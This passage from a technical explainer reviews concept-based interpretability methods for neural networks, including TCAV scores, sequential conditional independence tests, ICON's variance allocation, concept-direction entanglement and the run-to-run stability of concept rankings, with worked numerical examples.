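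Teneggi and Sulam also rank concepts by how many rounds the wealth takes to reach 20. If the gambler always stakes half the money, a concept with a steady payoff of 0.4 multiplies the wealth by 1.2 each round, so the wealth reaches 20 after 17 rounds. With a payoff of 0.04, it takes 152 rounds. The first concept ranks higher because the evidence for it builds up faster.

Ranking concepts by how quickly their tests reject avoids comparing p-values from different numbers of runs, but it doesn't measure the size of an effect. The tests adjust to the spread of the outputs, so dividing every output by 100 wouldn't change the ranking, just as shrinking every gradient doesn't change TCAV scores. Teneggi and Sulam also note that they have no statistical guarantees about how long a test takes to reject.

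When an analyst tests several concepts, some will cross the threshold by luck, so the analyst raises the threshold. With 20 concepts, the first must reach a wealth of 400, the second 200 and the third 133 to limit the false discovery rate to 5%. This rate is the expected proportion of concepts on the final list that don't belong there. The guarantee doesn't cover the order of the concepts on the list.

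### What a rejection means

Teneggi and Sulam tried the tests on a network that counts coloured digits in a grid and is more than 99% accurate. They generated the pictures so that the number of blue zeros influenced the number of green fives, and the numbers of green fives and orange threes together influenced the number of red threes. The number of blue zeros is therefore correlated with the number of red threes, but gives no further information about it once the analyst knows the number of green fives.

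The global test ranked blue zeros above two kinds of digit that had no connection with red threes. The conditional test kept false rejections for blue zeros within the 5% limit, but it needed more data. With only 100 images, it ranked the unrelated blue twos above the green fives.

In single pictures, the local test found green fives important to the network's count of red threes whenever there were orange threes too. A saliency map highlighted only the red threes. Teneggi and Sulam present this as a weakness of the map, but a network can count red threes by looking only at them. The test didn't hold the true number of red threes fixed, and pictures with more green fives tend to contain a different number of red threes. The output would therefore vary with green fives even if the network ignored them. Rejecting the hypothesis shows a link between a concept and the output that the concepts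 held fixed don't account for, which is weaker evidence than an intervention would give.

They also tested eight vision-language models on photographs of ten kinds of animal, using ten attributes common in each animal and ten absent from it. They counted each method's top ten attributes as important and compared them with the attributes the animal has. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the global test scored 0.65, the conditional test 0.57 and the weights of a separately trained linear model 0.53. The conditional test's lower score than the global test's doesn't show that it is worse, because a good conditional test should leave out attributes that the animal has but that are redundant for the network.

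The 5% guarantee also depends on the fake records being realistic. He and Sutherland (2026) explain in *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* that, without further assumptions, no test of conditional independence can both control false rejections in every case and detect real dependence. The usual assumption is that the analyst knows exactly how the tested concept varies with the others. If the analyst has only an estimate, the real and fake records differ slightly even when the concept adds nothing, and with enough data the gambler can profit from the difference.

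He and Sutherland ran three earlier betting tests on pictures for which the null hypothesis was true, estimating the distribution as the data arrived. The rate at which these tests wrongly rejected the hypothesis quickly approached 100%. Their own test did much better, although it also has no exact guarantee when the distribution is estimated. Teneggi and Sulam's test wasn't among the three, but it also relied on estimated distributions for the photographs.

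### How ICON divides up a layer

Conditional tests show whether a concept adds anything, but they don't show how much. ICON, which stands for Independent Canonical Concepts, estimates how much by dividing a layer's variance among the concepts. Rane and colleagues start with a trained network and an auditing dataset, a set of labelled inputs that the network didn't see in training. They make one table of activations and another of concepts. The second table also includes the outcome that the network predicts, such as whether a person binge-drinks. After scaling every column to the same spread, they take four steps:

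1. **Find the strongest link.** A method called partial least squares looks for the weighted mix of concepts and the weighted mix of activations that vary together most strongly. The two mixes form a component.
2. **Subtract it and repeat.** The program removes this component from both tables and looks for the next. It stops when a new component accounts for less than 1% of the total squared covariance between the tables.
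3. **Allocate the variance.** Within each component, the program ranks the concepts by their squared weights. It uses the top concept to predict the mix of activations, then adds the others one by one. Each concept gets credit only for the variance that those ahead of it left unexplained.
4. **Add up the credit.** A concept's importance is its total credit over all components, as a share of the layer's variance:

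Imp(cₖ) = Σᵢ ‖γᵢ‖² ΔSSᵢₖ / Var(H).

Here ΔSSᵢₖ is the credit from step 3 for concept k in component i, ‖γᵢ‖² converts it from variance in the mix to variance in the whole layer, and Var(H) is the layer's total variance. The remainder is the unexplained share, so all the shares add up to 1.

If ICON analysed the logit in the opening example, sex would get 40%, income would get 0% and 60% would be unexplained. If the analyst had left sex off the list, income would get 10% and the unexplained share would rise to 90%. ICON can discount income only if the list includes the concept that income is correlated with. A large unexplained share suggests that a concept may be missing, but doesn't show which one.

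### A simulation with known answers

Rane and colleagues tested ICON on simulated images for which they could calculate the correct shares. They defined 100 concepts, of which 15 influenced the images. Another 60 had no influence but were correlated with one of those 15. They trained 90 networks and compared ICON with seven other methods, including linear probes (classifiers that measure how well a concept can be decoded), two scores based on CAVs, and Shapley values. Each method received 500 images and 30 of the concepts.

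The error in the table is half the sum of the absolute differences between the true and estimated shares. It is 0 for a perfect answer and 1 for complete disagreement.

| Layer | ICON | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Two before the logit | 0.34 | 0.52 (variance explained by each concept alone) |
| One before the logit | 0.22 | 0.39 (variance explained given all the others) |
| The logit | 0.15 | 0.14 (variance explained given all the others) |

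ICON had the lowest error in the two inner layers, but ordinary regression did slightly better at the logit. The logit is a single number, which makes regression more stable.

Most of the error in the other methods in the inner layers came from irrelevant correlated concepts and from two concepts that influenced both the image and the outcome. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the linear probe's scores for irrelevant concepts grew 8 to 12 times larger, while ICON's grew by at most a fifth. ICON also needed less data. One layer before the logit, its error levelled off at about 250 images, while ordinary regression needed about 5,000 to match it.

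The simulation favors ICON in two ways. First, the correct answer is a share of the layer's variance, which ICON estimates but probes and CAVs were never meant to measure. Second, the 15 influential concepts were independent, so whenever two concepts overlapped, at least one was irrelevant, and giving the overlap to the stronger one was usually right. The simulation therefore doesn't test what happens when a network uses two correlated concepts.

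### Skin cancer and an artificial shortcut

For a more realistic test, Rane and colleagues added a black microscope border to some melanoma images in a skin cancer dataset. They trained ten networks, with the border on between 0% and 90% of the melanoma images, and audited all ten on the same test images. ICON's share for the border in the final logits rose from about 0% to 43%. These are shares of only the variance that the listed concepts and disease classes explain together.

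They also audited the network trained without the border, using test sets in which the correlation between the border and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON assigned the border less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers on every test set. The share assigned by the linear probe rose with the correlation and reached 12%, although the network did not change.

A second test added a timestamp that none of the networks had seen. It often appeared on images with the microscope border, which the audited network had learned to use. ICON again gave the timestamp an importance of less than 1%. One CAV score gave it about 9%, and the other varied between 0.5% and 11% across test sets.

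Rane and colleagues treat the true importance of an object absent from the training data as zero in these layers. This is reasonable if importance means reliance on a learned shortcut, but such an object can still change a network's output. Adding the border to individual images and recording the change in the logits would show whether it does so in this network.

Further evidence came from comparing layers in the clean network and in one trained with the border on 40% of melanoma images. The border was visible in the early layers of both. In later layers, it faded in the clean network but persisted up to the logits in the network trained with the border. A linear probe showed only slight and inconsistent differences between the two networks.

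The unexplained share was at least about 80% in every hidden layer of both networks. At the logits it was about 55% for the clean network and 42% for the one that used the border. A high share may mean that the list lacks an important concept or that the network encodes a listed concept nonlinearly, and ICON can't distinguish the two. Early layers also contain many image details that later layers discard, so a large unexplained share is more informative near the output.

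### Two audits of brain scans

Rane and colleagues then audited two networks for which nobody knew the right answer. They used 30 concepts, including income, blood pressure and scanner settings, along with each network's outcome.

One network distinguished binge drinkers from other people with 60.0% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. ICON attributed about 40% of the logit's variance to sex. After it accounted for sex, binge-drinking status explained almost no additional variance. The linear probe also ranked sex highly, but it assigned importance to binge drinking and several health-related concepts too.

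To check the result, the network was retrained on a sample in which sex was unrelated to binge drinking. Its accuracy fell to 53.3%, losing about two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. This supports ICON's result, although the retrained network is a different one and its remaining 3.3-point advantage suggests a weak signal besides sex.

The other network estimated people's ages with an average error of 2.89 years. ICON attributed about 77% of the variance in the network's estimates to true age and less than 1% to a few other concepts, and left about 22% unexplained. The probe gave high scores to employment status and sex, among other concepts.

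The figure for age is less reassuring than it looks, because a shortcut works by being correlated with the outcome, and ICON can attribute the variance they share to the outcome. Suppose half the variance in a network's output comes from the type of scanner and half from anatomy, and the analyst lists only the scanner and the outcome as concepts. If the output correlates at 0.9 with the outcome, and the part of the outcome that the network misses is unrelated to the scanner, ICON attributes 81% to the outcome and only 3% to the scanner.

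Rane and colleagues ran follow-up tests on eight concepts, the top five from each method apart from age. For six of them, they compared the network's error on a sample in which the concept was unrelated to age with its error on a matched sample that kept the usual correlation with age. They also tested whether each of the eight concepts was related to the network's estimate after accounting for age and the other seven.

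| Concept | ICON share | Probe score | Change in error (years) | Significant link given the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of scan | 0.4% | 0.001 | Not testable | Yes |
| Reaction time | 0.1% | 0.082 | +0.010 | Yes |
| Frequency of alcohol use | 0.1% | 0.007 | −0.031 | Yes |
| Scanner table position | 0.1% | 0.000 | −0.069 | No |
| Blood pressure | 0.1% | 0.072 | +0.038 | No |
| Household income | 0.0% | 0.072 | +0.024 | No |
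| Sex | 0.0% | 0.108 | −0.002 | No |
| Employment status | 0.0% | 0.360 | Not testable | No |

None of the changes in error was significant, which is good evidence that the network doesn't use those six concepts as substitutes for age. The three concepts with significant links were also ICON's top three after age, but the match is slightly less clear than it appears because blood pressure narrowly missed the significance threshold (p = 0.0065 against a limit of 0.00625). Employment status, the probe's top concept, had no significant link, but the sample needed for the other test could not be constructed because some age groups contained no retired people.

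### Where the shared variance goes

When two concepts share variance, ICON assigns all of the shared part to the concept with the larger weight. Rane and colleagues describe this as a convention, since the data don't determine which concept the shared part belongs to. To see how much this convention matters, suppose a logit equals 0.55 × A + 0.45 × B, where A and B have the same spread and a correlation of 0.8.

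| Rule | Share for A | Share for B |
|---|---|---|
| Score each concept alone | 92% | 88% |
| Score each concept given the other | 12% | 8% |
| Shapley values | 52% | 48% |
| ICON | 92% | 8% |

The network uses the two concepts almost equally, but ICON gives A more than 11 times as much credit as B. If chance variation in a small auditing dataset made B look slightly stronger, B would get 88% and A 12%. The top concept's share also isn't really conditional on the other concepts, because A would get the same 92% if the analyst scored it alone.

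*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) argues that the purpose of the score determines whether such effects of correlation are a distortion. ICON's rule suits an analyst who wants a short list of suspected shortcuts to investigate, but it suits a discrimination audit less well. If A were a person's neighbourhood and B their race, a share of 8% for race could hide a substantial direct effect.

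A concept's share of variance also differs from its effect on the output. In a hidden layer, a concept can explain much of the variance in activations even if later layers don't use that variance, as with grass in the St Bernard example. Even when variance is measured at the logit, the share depends on how common the concept is. If a ruler appears in 1% of skin images and adds 10 points to the melanoma logit, it contributes about 1 unit of variance (0.01 × 0.99 × 10²). A skin marking that appears in half the images and adds 2 points also contributes 1 unit (0.5 × 0.5 × 2²). The two get equal shares, although removing the ruler from an image would change the logit five times as much as removing the marking.

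Conditioning can also hide a real effect. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) gives the example of a variable that affects the outcome only through a second variable. Once the analyst knows the second variable, the first adds no information about the outcome, although changing it would change the outcome. In the dementia example, age would likewise add no information once the analyst knows ventricle volume.

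Perfectly correlated concepts are the limiting case. Raskutti and colleagues consider a function that averages two variables which are always equal in the data. Neither variable adds information once the other is known, so both have a conditional importance of zero, although the function uses both. A function that used only one of them would give the same outputs on all the observed data. To tell the two functions apart, an analyst would need inputs in which the variables differ.

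## Whether the scored direction means what its label says

A score computed from a concept's direction measures the importance of that direction, which is the concept's importance only if the direction represents that concept and nothing else. The analyst infers the direction's label from the example pictures, which may have more in common than the label suggests.

Suppose an analyst collects photographs with and without grass. Stripes appear in 80% of the grass photographs, because many of them show zebras, and in 20% of the others. The layer has two activations, one for grass and one for stripes, each 1 when the feature is present and 0 otherwise. To find a direction for grass, the analyst takes the average activations for the grass photographs and subtracts the averages for the others. The difference is 1 for the grass activation and 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for the stripes activation, so the direction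 is (1, 0.6).

If the "grass" direction has a component of 1 along grass and 0.6 along stripes, and the zebra logit is 0 × grass + 4 × stripes, the logit's sensitivity to that direction is 0 × 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 on every image. The TCAV score for grass is therefore 1, the highest possible, although grass has no effect on the logit. A significance test wouldn't reveal the mistake, because new photographs with the same mixture of grass and stripes would give nearly the same direction.

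| Photograph | Activations (grass, stripes) | Position along the "grass" direction | Zebra logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass and stripes | (1, 1) | 1.6 | 4 |
| Grass only | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Stripes only | (0, 1) | 0.6 | 4 |
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

### Entanglement

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, call this problem entanglement. By their definition, the CAV v₁ for one concept is entangled with a second concept if

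a₂⁺ · v₁ > a₂⁻ · v₁

for every a₂⁺ and a₂⁻, where a₂⁺ is the activations of an example of the second concept and a₂⁻ is the activations of one of its negative examples. In words, every picture with the second concept lies further along the first concept's direction than every picture without it.

Whether a direction meets this definition depends on which example pictures are used. If the examples for stripes are striped and plain pieces of cloth, the "grass" direction puts the striped ones at 0.6 and the plain ones at 0, so it is entangled with stripes. If the negatives also include a lawn, which lies at 1, the direction no longer meets the definition, but the score for grass is just as misleading. In their experiments, Nicolson and colleagues measure the degree of entanglement by the cosine similarity between two CAVs, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

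Elements is a dataset of artificial images for studying entanglement with known answers. Each image contains several shapes, and researchers can set each shape's colour, brightness, size, texture and position, and decide which properties occur together. Networks were trained on three versions of the dataset. When every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity. When only triangles could be red, the similarity was slightly positive. When red and triangles always occurred together, the two CAVs were almost as similar to each other as to themselves.

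Even the slight similarity affected the scores. One class, "striped triangles", depended only on texture and shape. In the network trained on all combinations, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores across several layers. In the network trained on images where only triangles could be red, "red" also scored high. Nicolson and colleagues think this network is unlikely to use red, because it correctly classified all 2,374 test images of striped triangles. Perfect accuracy shows that the network can classify striped triangles without red, but red might still raise the logit for that class. Recolouring a triangle and running the network again would test this.

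CAVs for mutually exclusive concepts often had negative similarity. The direction for "red" therefore also meant "not blue" and "not green". As with a relative CAV, "red" could get a positive score only because blue lowers the logit.

### Spatial dependence

A direction can also represent a concept in only one part of the image. Many image classifiers are convolutional networks, whose activations form a grid with a separate set of numbers for each region. If all the striped examples have stripes on the left, the CAV may represent "stripes on the left".

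Nicolson and colleagues call a CAV v spatially dependent with respect to two locations if

a⁺(location 1) · v > a⁺(location 2) · v

for every pair of examples that show the concept in those locations. This is possible only if the layer's activations contain information about where the concept is. To check for it, they arrange the entries of the CAV in the same grid as the activations and calculate the length of the part belonging to each region. Regions where the length is close to zero contribute almost nothing to the TCAV score.

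Analysts can also use spatial dependence to test whether a network relies on a concept's position. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognise striped triangles only on the left of the picture, and made separate CAVs for stripes on each side. "Stripes on the left" scored high, while the scores for "stripes on the right" often didn't differ significantly from those of random directions. An ordinary CAV for stripes also scored high, so its score alone wouldn't have revealed that the network depended on position.

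### Plausible scores from a melanoma classifier

Nicolson and colleagues then audited a network that detects melanoma in skin images. They used 70 images per concept to make CAVs for signs that dermatologists look for, such as irregular streaks, and for possible shortcuts, such as rulers and dark corners. With random images as negatives, the classifiers for the medical signs were only 50% to 65% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. When the negatives were instead images that experts had labelled as lacking the sign, accuracy rose to 60% to 75%. The classifiers for the shortcuts reached 80% to 90%.

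The TCAV scores looked reassuring with either set of negatives, because irregular signs scored high for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect, and many scores were consistent across layers.

The similarities between the CAVs were less reassuring, because with the "absent" negatives, CAVs for signs with opposite meanings were often more similar to each other than to any other CAV. The CAV for "regular vascular structures" had a similarity of 0.11 with the one for "irregular vascular structures" and zero or less with all the others. This pattern disappeared with random negatives. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that it arose because the two concepts shared negatives. Both directions lead from skin without vascular structures to skin with them, so both partly mean "has vascular structures".

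They concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could produce meaningful scores. A similarity of 0.11 is small, so the low accuracy is arguably the stronger reason to doubt them. Either way, scores that match medical knowledge are not evidence that the directions match their labels.

The choice of negative examples partly defines the concept. A relative CAV that contrasts irregular vascular structures with regular ones should remove what the two have in common. *ConEx* uses examples of the other concepts, instead of random pictures, as the negatives for each concept. Its direction for a wheel would mean "wheel, as opposed to the other concepts on the list", and would change if the list changed.

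The CAV for "dark borders" depended mostly on the top of the image, which suggested that the positive examples had borders mainly there. Flipping the images at random made the classifiers for the shortcuts more accurate and gave significant scores in more layers, but the scores for the ruler still had opposite meanings in different layers.

### Why accuracy does not certify a direction

Analysts usually check a CAV by measuring how accurately it separates new examples, but the "grass" direction would pass this test. Photographs with grass lie at 1 or above and the rest lie at 0.6 or below, so a threshold of 0.8 separates them without error.

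Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a general proof that a score can detect a concept perfectly and still depend on a rival concept. Let T be 1 when the concept is present and 0 otherwise, define N the same way for the rival, and let α be any number between 0 and 1. T and T + αN both rank every example with the concept above every example without it, so both have an AUC of 1, but only T + αN changes when the rival changes. The "grass" direction is an example with α = 0.6.

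Klein then measured the problem in two language models by training many linear classifiers on their activations. One set learned to tell good service from bad from restaurant reviews in which opinions of the food and the service agreed 90% of the time. In the model Qwen2.5-7B, several of these classifiers were statistically as accurate as the best one, yet changing only the opinion of the food moved their "service" scores by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service. Classifiers that distinguished surgeons from nurses in short biographies were also equally accurate, but swapping the person's gender moved their scores by 9% to 42% of the gap between the occupations.

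These results depend on the edits changing only the rival concept. Klein screened the edits with two language models, and only 41% of the edits to the restaurant reviews passed.

A classifier trained to detect a concept in an image model can have high accuracy even when none of its training pictures contain the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested 148 concepts, such as "horse" and "car", in ResNet50. For each concept, they trained an ordinary classifier and collected 50 pictures that it wrongly labelled as containing the concept. They then trained a second classifier with these mistakes as its positive examples. The second classifiers identified the concepts with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones.

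The two classifiers' CAVs had an average similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between "sink" and "toilet". Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues attribute this to both classifiers relying on features that merely accompany the concept, such as roads for cars. Part of the similarity comes from the design, though, because the second classifier's examples were selected using the ordinary one. Some of the ordinary classifier's mistakes may also involve real parts of the concept, such as the wheels of a motorcycle when the concept is "car".

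### Measuring alignment

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three other measures of whether a CAV represents its concept:

- **Hard accuracy** is the accuracy after replacing the background of each test picture with a random one that doesn't contain the concept.
- **The segmentation score** is the share of the evidence for the concept that comes from inside the object's outline.
- **Augmentation robustness** measures how little the position along the CAV changes, relative to the total change in the activations, when the analyst alters the picture without changing the concept, for instance by flipping it.

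The table compares CAVs from classifiers, from differences between average activations, and from a method that fits the CAV to the object's outline. In the last two rows, the CAV has the same weights at every position in the picture.

| CAV | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% |
| Difference of averages | 80.4% | 53.5% | 14.3% |
| Fitted to outlines | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23.1% |
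| Classifier, same weights everywhere | 84.8% | 57.1% | 18.6% |
| Fitted to outlines, same weights everywhere | 72.8% | 60.7% | 22.5% |

With new backgrounds, the ordinary classifiers did only slightly better than guessing. The pasted pictures may be unusual inputs for the network, which could explain part of the drop. But the CAVs fitted to outlines lost much less accuracy on the same pictures, so the ordinary classifiers probably relied partly on the backgrounds.

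The other two measures are harder to interpret. A CAV that responded evenly to the whole picture would have a segmentation score equal to the share of the picture that the object fills, so a score of 16% could be good for a small object and poor for a large one. Robustness was above 0.9 out of a perfect 1 for every method, but in a layer with thousands of activations a random direction would also score close to 1, because it would be nearly at right angles to almost any change.

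### Classifier CAVs and pattern CAVs

*Navigating Neural Space* argues that classifiers are unsuitable for finding a concept's direction because they are trained to separate the examples as well as possible. Suppose one activation equals the concept plus the picture's brightness, and another equals brightness alone. A classifier can separate the examples perfectly with weights of (1, −1), which cancel out the brightness. But adding the concept to a picture changes only the first activation, so the concept's true direction is (1, 0). If the logit equals the second activation, the classifier's CAV of (1, −1) gives the concept a sensitivity of −1, although adding the concept wouldn't change the logit.

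The proposed alternative is a pattern CAV, which measures how each activation varies with the concept label t:

v = cov(A, t) / var(t).

A is the table of activations, with one row per picture. For yes-or-no labels, v points in the same direction as the average activation of pictures with the concept minus the average for pictures without it. In the brightness example, this gives (1, 0) if the two groups are equally bright on average.

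To test pattern CAVs, the researchers added artificial concepts, such as a timestamp, to medical images and compared the network's activations for each image with and without the concept. This comparison gave them the true direction for each image. In all 13 convolutional layers of one network, pattern CAVs were closer to the true direction than classifier CAVs, although classifier CAVs separated the examples better.

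Another test used artificial birds whose species depended on one part, such as the beak, while the other parts varied at random. An accurate network has to use that part, so the part's TCAV score should be far from 0.5. Pattern CAVs gave the largest possible distance from 0.5 in all three networks tested, but classifier CAVs did so in only one. But scores of 0 and 1 are equally far from 0.5, so this measure can't detect a direction that points the wrong way.

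A better direction also helped to remove a shortcut. The researchers retrained a network to be less sensitive to the timestamp direction. The share of its saliency map on the timestamp fell from 62% to 26% with a pattern CAV, but only to 54% with the best classifier CAV. In two other networks, neither kind of CAV made much difference.

In the comparison by Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, pattern CAVs did slightly worse than classifier CAVs on accuracy, hard accuracy and the segmentation score. The kind of concept may explain the disagreement. A timestamp added by a program isn't tied to particular scenery, but cars usually appear with roads. Averaging removes brightness or noise unrelated to the concept, but it keeps anything that accompanies the concept, such as the stripes in the "grass" direction. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues point out that if 99 of 100 positive pictures share an irrelevant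 feature, the one exception barely changes the average. A classifier can give such exceptions more weight. Classifier CAVs also became more accurate with more training pictures, while pattern CAVs did not.

*ConceptBasis* (2026) deals with correlated concepts by regressing the activations on all the concept labels together, which estimates all the directions jointly. In the grass example, this would give (1, 0) for grass and (0, 1) for stripes. Like ICON, it can account only for concepts on the analyst's list.

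### Important concepts that are not in the picture

A simple test of a ranking is whether the top-ranked concept appears in the picture. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* applies this test to photographs of 200 bird species, labeled for 112 concepts such as "white throat". The researchers measured how far each photograph lay along each concept's CAV and trained a final layer to predict the species from these values. A concept's importance for a photograph was its value multiplied by its weight for the predicted species.

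The top-ranked concept was present in 55.4% of the correctly classified photographs and 49.3% of all test photographs. Of the five highest-ranked concepts for each correctly classified photograph, 45.8% were present. In one case where the top-ranked concept was absent, it was "white throat" for an American redstart with a black throat.

The CAVs may still be correct despite these figures. When the researchers ranked concepts by value alone, the top one was present in 85.4% of correctly classified photographs. The problem arose when they multiplied the values by the weights. A negative value multiplied by a negative weight gives a positive contribution, so "white throat" could rank first because its absence is evidence for a redstart. If users were shown the sign of the value, they could tell whether the explanation is "white throat" or "no white throat".

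The results of the location test are more worrying. For each top-ranked concept tied to a body part, the researchers marked the twelfth of the photograph where the concept's direction was most active. This area contained the centre of the right body part only 13.3% of the time, compared with about 8% for a randomly placed area of the same size. Even when they marked half the photograph, the figure was 59.0%. Many of the activity maps covered the whole bird, so a direction called "grey leg" may represent a kind of bird that tends to have grey legs.

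### Testing whether a label fits

Researchers also label single neurons, and directions found without labelled examples. They usually check a label by seeing whether it matches the pictures that activate the neuron or direction most strongly. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows why this check is not enough. For example, a neuron might be active on pictures of two dogs and a cat, but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo.

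| Label | Active pictures that match the label | Matching pictures that are active | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 67% | 100% | 67% |
| Cat | 33% | 100% | 33% |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Animal | 100% | 50% | 50% |

An analyst can identify the right label by measuring overlap, which is the number of pictures that both activate the direction and match the label, divided by the number that do either. If the direction responds to pets, an analyst who checks only the active pictures could mislabel it "animal", since every pet is an animal, and one who checks only the pictures that match the label could mislabel it "dog", since every dog picture is active.

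Oikarinen and colleagues proposed two sanity checks for any measure of how well a label fits. One deletes a random half of a concept's positive labels, and the other doubles the number of positive labels by adding wrong ones. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. Of the 18 measures they tried, only five passed both checks: overlap, correlation, cosine similarity, the F1 score and the area under the precision-recall curve. Accuracy failed both, largely because most concepts are rare. If a concept appears in one picture out of 1,000, wrongly labelling a second picture as positive changes the accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

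Even a measure that passes can fail to detect a wrong direction if the test pictures contain the same correlation as the examples. Suppose half the photographs in the opening example contain grass. Positions along the "grass" direction then have a correlation of 0.94 with grass and 0.83 with stripes, but the correlation with stripes could be due only to how often grass and stripes occur together. In photographs where the two are unrelated, positions along this direction would still have a correlation of 0.51 with stripes, whereas a clean grass direction would have none.

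### Checks that can reveal a wrong label

Analysts can start by calculating the similarity between every pair of CAVs. In the grass example, if half the photographs contain grass, the direction for stripes is (0.6, 1) and its similarity with the "grass" direction is 0.88. Some similarity is expected between related concepts, such as "blue" and "sky", but a label may be wrong if two CAVs are unexpectedly similar or if the CAVs for opposite concepts point the same way.

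*From Stories to Features* (2026) adds a way to judge whether two similar directions are different. It splits the examples for each concept in half, computes a direction from each half, and uses the disagreement between the two directions as a measure of noise. For every concept in the three models studied, the distance to the nearest other concept was more than 2.4 times the noise. This rules out duplicates, but two directions can be reliably different and still share a large component.

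Low similarity is weaker evidence, because the comparison leaves out any rival concept that nobody labelled. Directions that seem separate can also have overlapping effects. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied language models with sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and topic. Most elements in the sparse autoencoders were sensitive to only one of these concepts, yet pushing the activations along the best element for one concept often changed several concepts.

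Another check is to sort pictures by their position along the direction and look at the whole range, because the top pictures can hide a mixture. The highest-ranked photographs on the "grass" direction all show grass, but further down, striped objects without grass rank above photographs with neither, which shows that the direction also responds to stripes. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that maps of where the evidence for a concept comes from were more useful for spotting such problems than the top pictures alone. Their maps for "building" often highlighted the upper corners of the picture, where the classifier may have been detecting whether there was sky. Maps suit objects with a clear outline, but they can't show whether a direction for a property such as overall brightness is correct.

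The most direct remedy is to choose negative examples that contain the rival concept as often as the positive examples do, as with the surgical instruments in the polyp pictures. If stripes appear in half the grass photographs and half the others, the difference between the averages is (1, 0), and the zebra logit's sensitivity to grass falls from 2.4 to 0. Klein found that balanced training data had a similar effect in language models. With the most accurate classifiers trained on such data, swapping a person's gender moved the occupation score by no more than 8% of the gap between surgeons and nurses. In the restaurant reviews, though, changing the opinion of the food still moved Qwen2.5-7B's "service" score by up to 28%.

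When there are too few examples where the concept and its rival disagree to balance the training data, analysts can still use those examples to choose between classifiers. Klein picked the classifiers that did best on such cases, for example male nurses and female surgeons. For Qwen2.5-7B, this cut the average effect of gender from 22% to 13% of the gap and reduced AUC by only 0.001. Balancing the data and choosing between classifiers both require the analyst to think of the rival and find examples where it occurs separately. In the version of Elements where red and triangles always occur together, no choice of negatives from the dataset can separate them, so the analyst can score only "red triangle".

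## Whether the same analysis gives the same ranking twice

Concept rankings can change when someone repeats the analysis, even if each direction correctly represents the concept it is labelled with. The network's weights stay the same, so the change must come from the analyst's choices or from chance. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run may become 0.5 in the next, which changes the interpretation from a positive influence to no consistent influence.

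Not every such change is an error. Some choices alter the question that the score answers, so a different ranking may be correct.

| What changes | Should the ranking stay the same? |
|---|---|
| The draw of random pictures | Yes. The choice of random pictures has nothing to do with the network or the concept |
| The draw of concept pictures from one source | Yes. Each draw is a sample of the same concept |
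| The source of the concept pictures | Not necessarily. Striped cloth and striped animals may be different concepts to the network |
| The method for finding the direction | Yes, if both methods aim at the same direction |
| The layer | Not necessarily. Each layer may represent a different aspect of the concept |
| Slight noise in the pictures | Yes, if the pictures still show the same thing |

### More examples steady the direction but not always the score

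Wenkmann and Garreau keep the concept pictures fixed and let the number of random pictures, N, grow. They measure how much a CAV varies from run to run by adding up the variances of its entries, and prove that for large N this total falls in proportion to 1/N. Ten times as many random pictures therefore cut it by about 90%. The sensitivity S of a single input is a weighted sum of the CAV's entries, so its variance falls at the same rate.

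They tested this on images, tabular data, text and combinations of images and text, with N between 10 and 300. The table shows the variance of CAVs for striped, zigzagged and dotted textures in one layer of ResNet50, calculated from curves they fitted to their measurements.

| Method | N = 10 | N = 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Support vector machine | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.73 | 0.03 |

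The difference between averages comes closest to the predicted rate. With the support vector machine, the default in the original TCAV code, using 30 times as many random pictures reduced the variance by only about a third. Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) suggest in *E-TCAV* that the methods differ because a support vector machine places its boundary according to the few examples closest to it, while an average uses every example equally. A new draw of random pictures can therefore move the support vector machine's boundary a long way.

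The TCAV score can remain unstable even when the CAV stabilises. In most of Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments, the score's variance fell at first and then levelled off. They attribute this to inputs for which S is close to zero, where a slight change in the CAV flips the sign of S and so changes the score.

Averaging over many photographs doesn't remove this variation, because they all share one CAV and can switch between positive and negative together. Suppose 100 of 1,000 zebra photographs are borderline, and all of them count as positive in half the runs and none do in the other half. The score then has a standard deviation of 0.05. If the 100 switched independently, the standard deviation would be 0.005.

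If an input's sensitivity is small but not zero, its sign stops changing once N is large enough. The plateau may therefore be a slow decline that looks flat up to N = 300. The plateau also depends on the method. At N = 300, the fitted curves for support vector machines give the score a standard deviation of 0.06 for the image textures and 0.19 for groups of adjectives in a text classifier. For differences between averages, the standard deviations are 0.02 and 0.04.

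Aslam and colleagues found a similar contrast when they compared support vector machines with pattern CAVs, which for yes-or-no labels amount to differences between averages. In three networks that detect melanoma, pattern CAVs reduced the average standard deviation of the scores from 0.25–0.31 to 0.11–0.23, but in two of the three networks that classify artificial shapes, pattern CAVs made the scores slightly less stable.

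Random pictures are cheap, but they can't compensate for a shortage of concept pictures. For a difference between averages, *α-TCAV* gives the covariance of the CAV as

Cov(v) = Σ₁/n₁ + Σ₂/n₂,

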